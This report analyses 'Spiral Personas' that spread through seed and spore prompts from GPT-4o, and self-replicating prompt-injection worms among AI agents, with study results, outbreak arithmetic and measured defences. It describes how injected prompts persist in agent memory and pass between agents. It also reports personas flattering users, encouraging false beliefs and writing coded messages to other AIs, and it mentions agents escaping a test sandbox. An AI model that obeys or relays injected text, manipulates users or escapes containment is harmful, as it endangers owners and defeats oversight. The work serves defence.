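In the spring of 2025, many users of OpenAI's GPT-4o reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a character that claimed to be self-aware and wrote mystical texts about spirals and recursion. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) calls these characters Spiral Personas and describes two kinds of text that help them spread. A seed is a short prompt that evokes such a persona in a new conversation. A spore is a record of a specific persona, which a user can give to another model, or to the same model in a new chat, to restore that persona.

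Neither has to be a jailbreak. A seed may just ask for a style of conversation the model readily provides, but Lopez describes most seeds as somewhat like jailbreaks, often wrapped in odd pseudocode. A seed would count as an adversarial prompt if the developer had tried to stop the model from playing such characters.

Lopez found these cases by reading hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, without using AI tools. Lopez found almost none from before January 2025, then a few, then a sudden rise at the start of April. The timing suggests that an update of GPT-4o on 27 March caused the rise, although Lopez also suspects a memory feature that OpenAI added on 10 April.

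This method can show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is, because it finds only people who post in public. Lopez also had few full transcripts, so it's usually unclear what the user typed first. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update, Lopez reports that about 30% of cases led to a project, such as spreading seeds, running a forum or campaigning for AI rights. The true share is probably lower, because people with a project post more and are easier to find.

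It's also hard to tell how much the seeds contributed. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5 and judged by general impression that about half produced the right sort of persona. But GPT-4o would take up the same themes with no seed and little encouragement, so two users who copied nothing from each other may have ended up with similar personas because they used the same model.

### How a persona changes between models

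A seed can change much more from one copy to the next than an ordinary jailbreak does. Suppose a user pastes a seed into a chatbot, and the model replies in character, drawing on the seed, the user's earlier messages and its own training. When the user asks the persona for a text that would awaken others, the model writes a new seed. The next reader gets this second seed, and a different model may write the third. Software that groups prompts by shared wording would probably not connect the third seed to the first.

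A spore's text can stay exactly the same, but the new model still has to interpret it. Nearly all of the cases Lopez found began with GPT-4o, and users often moved the persona to another model later, frequently at the chatbot's suggestion. CivAI lists Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude among the models that could continue such a persona. Usually the user is the only one who judges whether the persona has returned, and that user wants it back.

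Lopez also ran a small test of how much meaning such messages convey to other models. Some personas wrote messages almost entirely in emojis and alchemical symbols, supposedly for other AI systems to read. Lopez gave one of these to several models, telling them only that it was intended for an AI. Most of the translations included the vague idea that mind and heart shouldn't be bound, but they differed in the details. Kimi K2 translated the message as advice on protecting human imagination. Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly responded that the message had no meaning. In a separate case, two chatbots whose users were pasting messages between them switched to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Some of the text became corrupted, and the spelling got much worse.

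These examples suggest that a detailed plan would not survive many such exchanges. The general themes could still last, because each new model can recreate them from a few hints.

### Users or personas

Lopez sees the persona as the one acting and calls it a parasite when it harms the user, for example by encouraging false beliefs. A commenter on the essay objected that this leaves out what the users believe. Someone who thinks a conscious being is in danger has an understandable reason to post its messages, even if the belief is wrong. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe.

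Lopez replied that the persona could still behave like a parasite even if users had good motives, and that many users acted partly because the chatbot had inflated their sense of importance. Another reader defended the approach, arguing that texts claiming to be conscious will spread whether or not the claim is true. The first commenter answered that this is a claim about psychology, because predicting which texts will spread requires knowing why people pass some on and ignore the rest.

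The objection is a good one, but the model is still part of the explanation. Users post because of their beliefs, and those beliefs come partly from the chatbot's messages. Complete transcripts would show who first proposed sharing a seed, but Lopez mostly lacks them. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critical response, argues that the user and the persona produce the story together, and that the underlying model strongly affects which personas appear.

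The same response questions whether the personas' shared vocabulary arose independently, because the models learned from much the same text and users were posting the results where others could find them. The response proposes training two otherwise identical models, one with and one without the Spiral texts posted after April 2025, and asking each neutral questions about what happens between chats. If only the model trained on those texts used the vocabulary, copying would be the likely explanation.

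Users can also end the process. One wrote that a persona's elaborate philosophy collapsed after six months, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged its claims. About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting such material after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. But OpenAI brought the model back within days, so its absence can't be the whole reason, and some users would have lost interest over seven months anyway.

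### Predictions from parasitology

*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that builds on Lopez's, asks what the comparison with parasites would predict. It treats the pattern of ideas as the parasite and the persona as a symptom. On this view, a persona can be sincerely friendly while the pattern behind it spreads in ways that harm people.

In biology, the way a parasite spreads affects how much harm it does. One that depends on long contact with its host does badly if the host dies early. The essay therefore predicts that personas will develop differently depending on how they spread. Those that rely on a long private relationship should become milder, while those that spread through mass posting or future training data can do more damage and still spread. The essay also predicts that features that help personas spread, such as requests for continuity, will last longer than decorative ones such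 as spirals. If developers try to block the personas, less recognisable variants should appear within months. The essay presents its last prediction, that cases will divide into very mild and very harmful ones, as the least certain.

The essay sets a test for the first prediction. If the personas still look much alike in late 2026, or if single personas use several routes at once, the comparison with parasites has little value. Lopez's original account already gives some evidence that single personas use several routes, since the same users often combined seeds, spores, forums and manifestos. The essay also notes that ideas can mix far more freely than genes, and that developers replace models within months, so a line of personas may die out before it specialises.

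### The first self-replicating prompts

A self-replicating prompt can spread between software agents regardless of what anyone believes. It is a prompt injection that also makes the model send the prompt on to other models. Researchers call such an attack a worm, after programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, such as the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet within hours in 1988.

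*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) summarises three early experiments. In Morris II, researchers put a prompt in an email to an AI assistant that searched old messages when it wrote new ones. The assistant found the prompt, leaked data and included the prompt in outgoing mail, where other assistants could pick it up. Agent Smith began with one altered image in the memory of one agent in a simulated population of up to a million. The agents chatted in pairs, and the jailbreak spread exponentially until it reached almost all of them. In Prompt Infection, agents within a single system relayed a prompt to one another.

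These experiments showed that copying was possible, mostly in simplified settings. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks like Morris II stopped when the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned message, because they had not changed the assistant itself.

### Agent worms in 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer and connects it to messaging services. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested three agent programs, which they did not name while the developers worked on fixes. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that never communicate directly and only read and write documents their users exchange. All these results come from closed tests. A hop is one transfer of a prompt from one agent to the next.

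| Study | Models | Reported success | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, Nemotron-3-Super, Kimi-K2.5 | 63% of 2,250 trials | 5 hops, the most the test allowed |
| Zha and Wang | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100%, number of trials not given | 3 hops |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | GPT-5.6 Luna (larger simulations) | 60–80% of agents reached | 8 hops |

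The percentages measure different things. Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the target agent saved the instructions, carried out a harmful task after a restart and then passed the instructions on. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the attack eventually reached 60–80% of a simulated population.

The choice of model made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' trials. The attack succeeded 84% of the time on MiniMax-M2.5 and 40% on Kimi-K2.5. Each trial allowed up to three attempts. Counting only the first, the success rates were 62% and 22%. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

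Attacks also succeeded more often when they arrived through an add-on package (82%) than through direct messages (55%) or web pages (51%). Zhang and colleagues report average success rates from 57% to 69% for the three attached tasks. With 750 trials for each task, that gap is too large to be chance, although they conclude that the task made no difference. The same method of spreading did work with all three tasks, much as a universal jailbreak works with many payloads. An adapted version also worked on a second agent program, Hermes Agent, in 57% of 60 trials.

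Zha and Wang got their prompt to travel three hops on each agent program, and three across different programs, with no human action after the first message. This is good evidence that the problem isn't limited to OpenClaw. Their perfect success rates are less informative, because Zha and Wang tested only two older models and don't say how many times they repeated the test.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* covers a more ordinary situation. Alice asks her assistant to summarise a report, and later to write a handover note that Bob's assistant reads. If the report contains a hidden prompt, Alice's assistant may store part of it in its private memory and copy that part into the note. It can then reach Bob's assistant even though the two assistants never exchange a message.

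The eight-hop chains relied on a service that the attacker controlled. In the main experiments, assistants sent their documents through this service, which put a complete copy of the prompt back in. The assistants had to remember the goal and a short instruction, but not reproduce the full text. The researchers argue that the assistants still did the copying, because the service had nothing to restore if an assistant forgot the instruction. That argument is fair, but the results provide little evidence of how far a prompt could spread if assistants had to reproduce it from memory.

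The researchers had also used an AI search program with no fixed budget to tune the wording separately for each model before they tried it on new documents and goals. The result shows that effective wording exists, but not that it is easy to find. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also mentions a less successful experiment by other researchers, in which a prompt carried by social-media posts never made a second hop.

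### How a message becomes lasting

A chatbot without memory forgets a prompt injection when the conversation ends. Many agents keep files of instructions, notes and unfinished tasks, so that they can continue work they started earlier. Zha and Wang describe how a message can become lasting in such an agent:

1. The agent reads a message or document that contains the prompt.
2. It writes the prompt, or a summary of it, into one of its files or its memory.
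3. The agent program loads that file again, at the next restart or on a schedule.
4. The model treats the text as part of its own instructions and writes a message that contains it.
5. Another agent reads the message, and the process starts again.

After the second step, the attacker doesn't have to send anything else, and deleting the original message doesn't affect the stored copy. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the stored text was still there every time. The agents carried out the attached task after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

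How agents pass a prompt on determines whether the copies stay exact. If an agent sends a link to a web page or recommends an add-on package, every recipient gets the same text. When a model has to type out the instructions itself, they change. Zhang and colleagues saw orders from a supposed coordinator turn into suggestions from a colleague, and precise steps become vague. Each further hop succeeded 96% of the time for packages, 86% for web pages and 74% for retyped messages. At those rates, four further hops in a row would all succeed about 85% of the time with packages but only 30% with retyped messages.

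When a model summarises a message containing an adversarial prompt, most of its changes weaken the prompt because, unlike a person rewording a jailbreak, the model doesn't test the result. The changes may still help the prompt get past a filter that looks for exact wording. Zha and Wang used software to search for prompts whose meaning survives summarising. They report that this improved retention but give no figures.

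### When an outbreak grows or dies out

An infected agent here means one that has stored the prompt and will send it on. Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many new infections each infected agent causes:

> new infections per agent = contacts before cleaning × chance that each contact succeeds

If an infected agent reaches 20 others before someone cleans it, and each contact succeeds 10% of the time, it infects two on average. Those two infect four, and the four infect eight. If each contact succeeds only 4% of the time, the average is 0.8, and each round of infections tends to be smaller than the last. An outbreak that starts with one agent then dies out after reaching an average of about five agents in total. The dividing line, an average of one new infection per infected agent, is called the epidemic threshold.

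Even if each agent infects two others on average, the spread can die out by chance, because the first agent may infect nobody. If each agent has 20 contacts and a 10% chance of infecting each one, the spread from a single agent dies out about 18% of the time.

Cleaning infected agents faster can limit spread as much as using a more resistant model. Suppose an infected agent contacts two others a day and infects 10% of them. If its owner cleans it after ten days, it makes 20 contacts and infects two others on average. If the owner cleans it after four days, it makes eight contacts and infects 0.8 on average. A more resistant model that lowered the success rate to 4% would also bring the average to 0.8, even with cleaning after ten days.

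Wang and Saxena apply this reasoning to published rates of successful prompt injection. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate in the benchmark they used, 10.7%, so ten contacts would be enough to cross the threshold. They calculate that one infected agent would start a lasting outbreak 14% of the time with ten contacts and 85% with 20. They call the injection rates upper reference points, because an agent that obeys an injected instruction may not pass it on. If only half of the deceived agents did so, it would take 19 contacts to cross the threshold instead of ten.

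Zhang and colleagues made a more alarming projection for 40,000 OpenClaw agents, each in contact with five others per round. In their model, the share of infected agents settled at 95% to 97% when owners cleaned 5% of infected agents each round, and at 37% to 58% when they cleaned half. But the model's success rates come from a quiet test network where the attacker could try three times. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, because real channels carry other messages, people may notice strange requests, and some owners change the default settings.

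The projection may be too low in one respect. It uses the rate at which an agent both carried out the harmful task and passed the prompt on, but spread depends only on passing the prompt on. Kimi-K2.5 did both in 40% of trials but passed the prompt on in 55%.

### Network structure and changing models

The simple calculation assumes that all agents have about the same number of contacts, but real networks usually have a few very well-connected members. Suppose 900 agents have ten contacts each and 100 agents have 110 each. The average is still 20, but the well-connected agents account for 11,000 of the 20,000 contacts, so a message has a 55% chance of going to one of them. A newly infected agent therefore has about 65 contacts on average. At a 4% success rate, it infects about 2.6 others, so an outbreak can grow even when the simple calculation predicts that it will die out. Protecting the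 100 well-connected agents would help far more than protecting 100 chosen at random.

Separating agents into groups limits how far a prompt can spread. If 21 agents talk only to one another, the prompt soon reaches only agents that already have it and can't spread outside the group. A shared forum removes this limit because the prompt can reach every agent that reads the forum.

The success rate also depends on which models the agents use. If every agent runs the same model, a prompt that works on one will probably work on the rest. Wang and Saxena found that 12 of the 15 published designs for AI trading agents used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Mixing models that resist different prompts can slow an outbreak, although some prompts transfer between models.

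A partial update may not be enough to stop an outbreak. Suppose a new model version lowers the success rate from 10% to 4% in the example with 20 contacts. Each infected agent then infects fewer than one other on average only if more than five-sixths of the agents run the new version. Attackers could also adapt the prompt to the new version, which would raise the success rate again.

### What happened on Moltbook

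Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became widely known in early 2026. The published evidence shows attempted prompt injections and poor security on the site, but not a worm, although it seemed a likely place for one because agents constantly read one another's posts.

Even the number of agents is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 February that Moltbook claimed 1.5 million autonomous agents, while Wiz, a cloud security company, found about 17,000 people behind them. Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote that the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. By the end of that week, the site's count was above 1.6 million, and Nagli told Fortune (2026) that he had directed his own agent to register a million users. If the count included those accounts, they made up more than 60% of it.

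A prompt injection can only affect an account that uses a language model to read posts. A script that posts fixed messages can't follow an injected prompt, though it can still post one. Counting every registered account would therefore greatly overstate how many agents a worm could infect.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites an assessment that flagged 506 prompt injection attacks in Moltbook's first 72 hours. Some could have pushed agents into voting for posts or following accounts. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed or whether any of them passed the text on. The institute warns that one injection could spread through the whole network, but presents this as a possibility.

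The best-documented failure on Moltbook was a conventional security flaw. Nagli told Fortune (2026) that the site's creator had built it entirely with AI coding tools and had left the database misconfigured. An attacker could exploit a flaw like that without persuading any agent to copy anything.

### Defences with measured effects

Some of the tested defences are instructions to the model to be careful. Others limit what the agent can do, regardless of what the model decides. Zhang and colleagues compared both kinds on four of their models. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 65% of the time on these models.

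| Defence | Full attack succeeded | Agent passed the prompt on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 76% |
| General written warning | 55% | not reported |
| Warning to treat outside text as data | 53% | not reported |
| Warning about changes to the agent's own settings | 37% | not reported |
| Limits on which commands the agent can run | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% |

The written warnings came from OpenClaw users who had shared them online. More than a third of attacks succeeded even against the most specific warning. Once an agent had saved the malicious instructions, they could end up in the same file as the warning, and the model often followed whichever gave more concrete steps.

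The limits on commands stopped the harmful tasks, so the full attack never succeeded, but 70% of agents still passed the prompt on. An owner who saw no damage could easily conclude that the agent was free of the prompt.

The sandbox runs the agent's tools in isolation and discards changes to its files at the end of each session, so the prompt never reached the agent's permanent files. This result depends on the sandbox rather than on the model's judgement, and should therefore hold for other prompts unless someone finds a way out of the sandbox. The sandbox would presumably also discard changes that the owner wanted.

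Few owners seem to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none had it switched on. This is only a rough guide to actual use, because just 14 of the files they collected came from active deployments, and people who publish their settings may be unusual.

Zha and Wang propose a more selective control. Their system labels text from outside sources, along with anything the agent writes after reading it. The agent can't load labelled files while it can still send messages or change important settings. They tested the system on one agent program, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They also give a proof that no such worm can spread if the system labels and checks everything correctly.

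That condition is demanding, and the control could be inconvenient. An assistant that has just read an outside email may be unable to forward a useful summary, because the system treats the summary as suspect. Zha and Wang say that ordinary work continued normally, but they don't report how often the control wrongly blocked actions or how much delay it caused.

Detectors are another option. Wang and Saxena report that the one built for Morris II caught every self-replicating prompt in its own evaluation and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. They also cite tests in which attackers who adapted to 12 published defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time, so attackers who knew about the detector could probably get some prompts past it too.

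To limit the attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an operator could block assistants from contacting unknown outside services. The assistants would then have to carry the prompt in memory, where it degrades. The researchers warn that such restrictions can fail, citing the OpenAI agents that escaped a filtered test environment in 2026 and operated inside Hugging Face's systems for days.

Nobody has measured a comparable defence against personas. Lopez recommends keeping Spiral texts out of training data, and *Persona Parasitology* suggests changing how models use memory. The closest thing to a measured result is the fall in activity after August 2025, which had several possible causes.

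### Why a new model version doesn't clean an agent

A model update replaces the weights, but an agent's stored instructions are in separate files or a memory database, so the updated agent normally loads those instructions as before. Otherwise, the owner would lose the agent's notes and settings with every update.

A new model version may refuse to follow the stored text, which would stop the harm for as long as the owner kept using that version. But the text would remain, and it could take effect again if the owner switched to a less resistant model. Zhang and colleagues' 90 trials restarted agents but didn't test switching models, so they don't measure how often a newer model would follow the text. Changing the agent program may not help either. Hermes Agent offers a tool for moving from OpenClaw, and any tool that copies an agent's old instructions could copy the malicious ones too.

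A spore also relies on text stored outside the model. Its author saves a persona there so that a user can deliberately restore it after an update. With an infected agent, the program reloads the text automatically, and the owner may not know it exists.

To clean an agent, the owner has to find and delete the stored text, or restore a copy of the files from before the infection. Exact copies of the prompt are easy to search for once someone has identified it, but retyped ones may look like any other note. If the agent's contacts still have the prompt, one of their messages can put it back the same day, so people whose agents share a channel would need to clean them all at about the same time.
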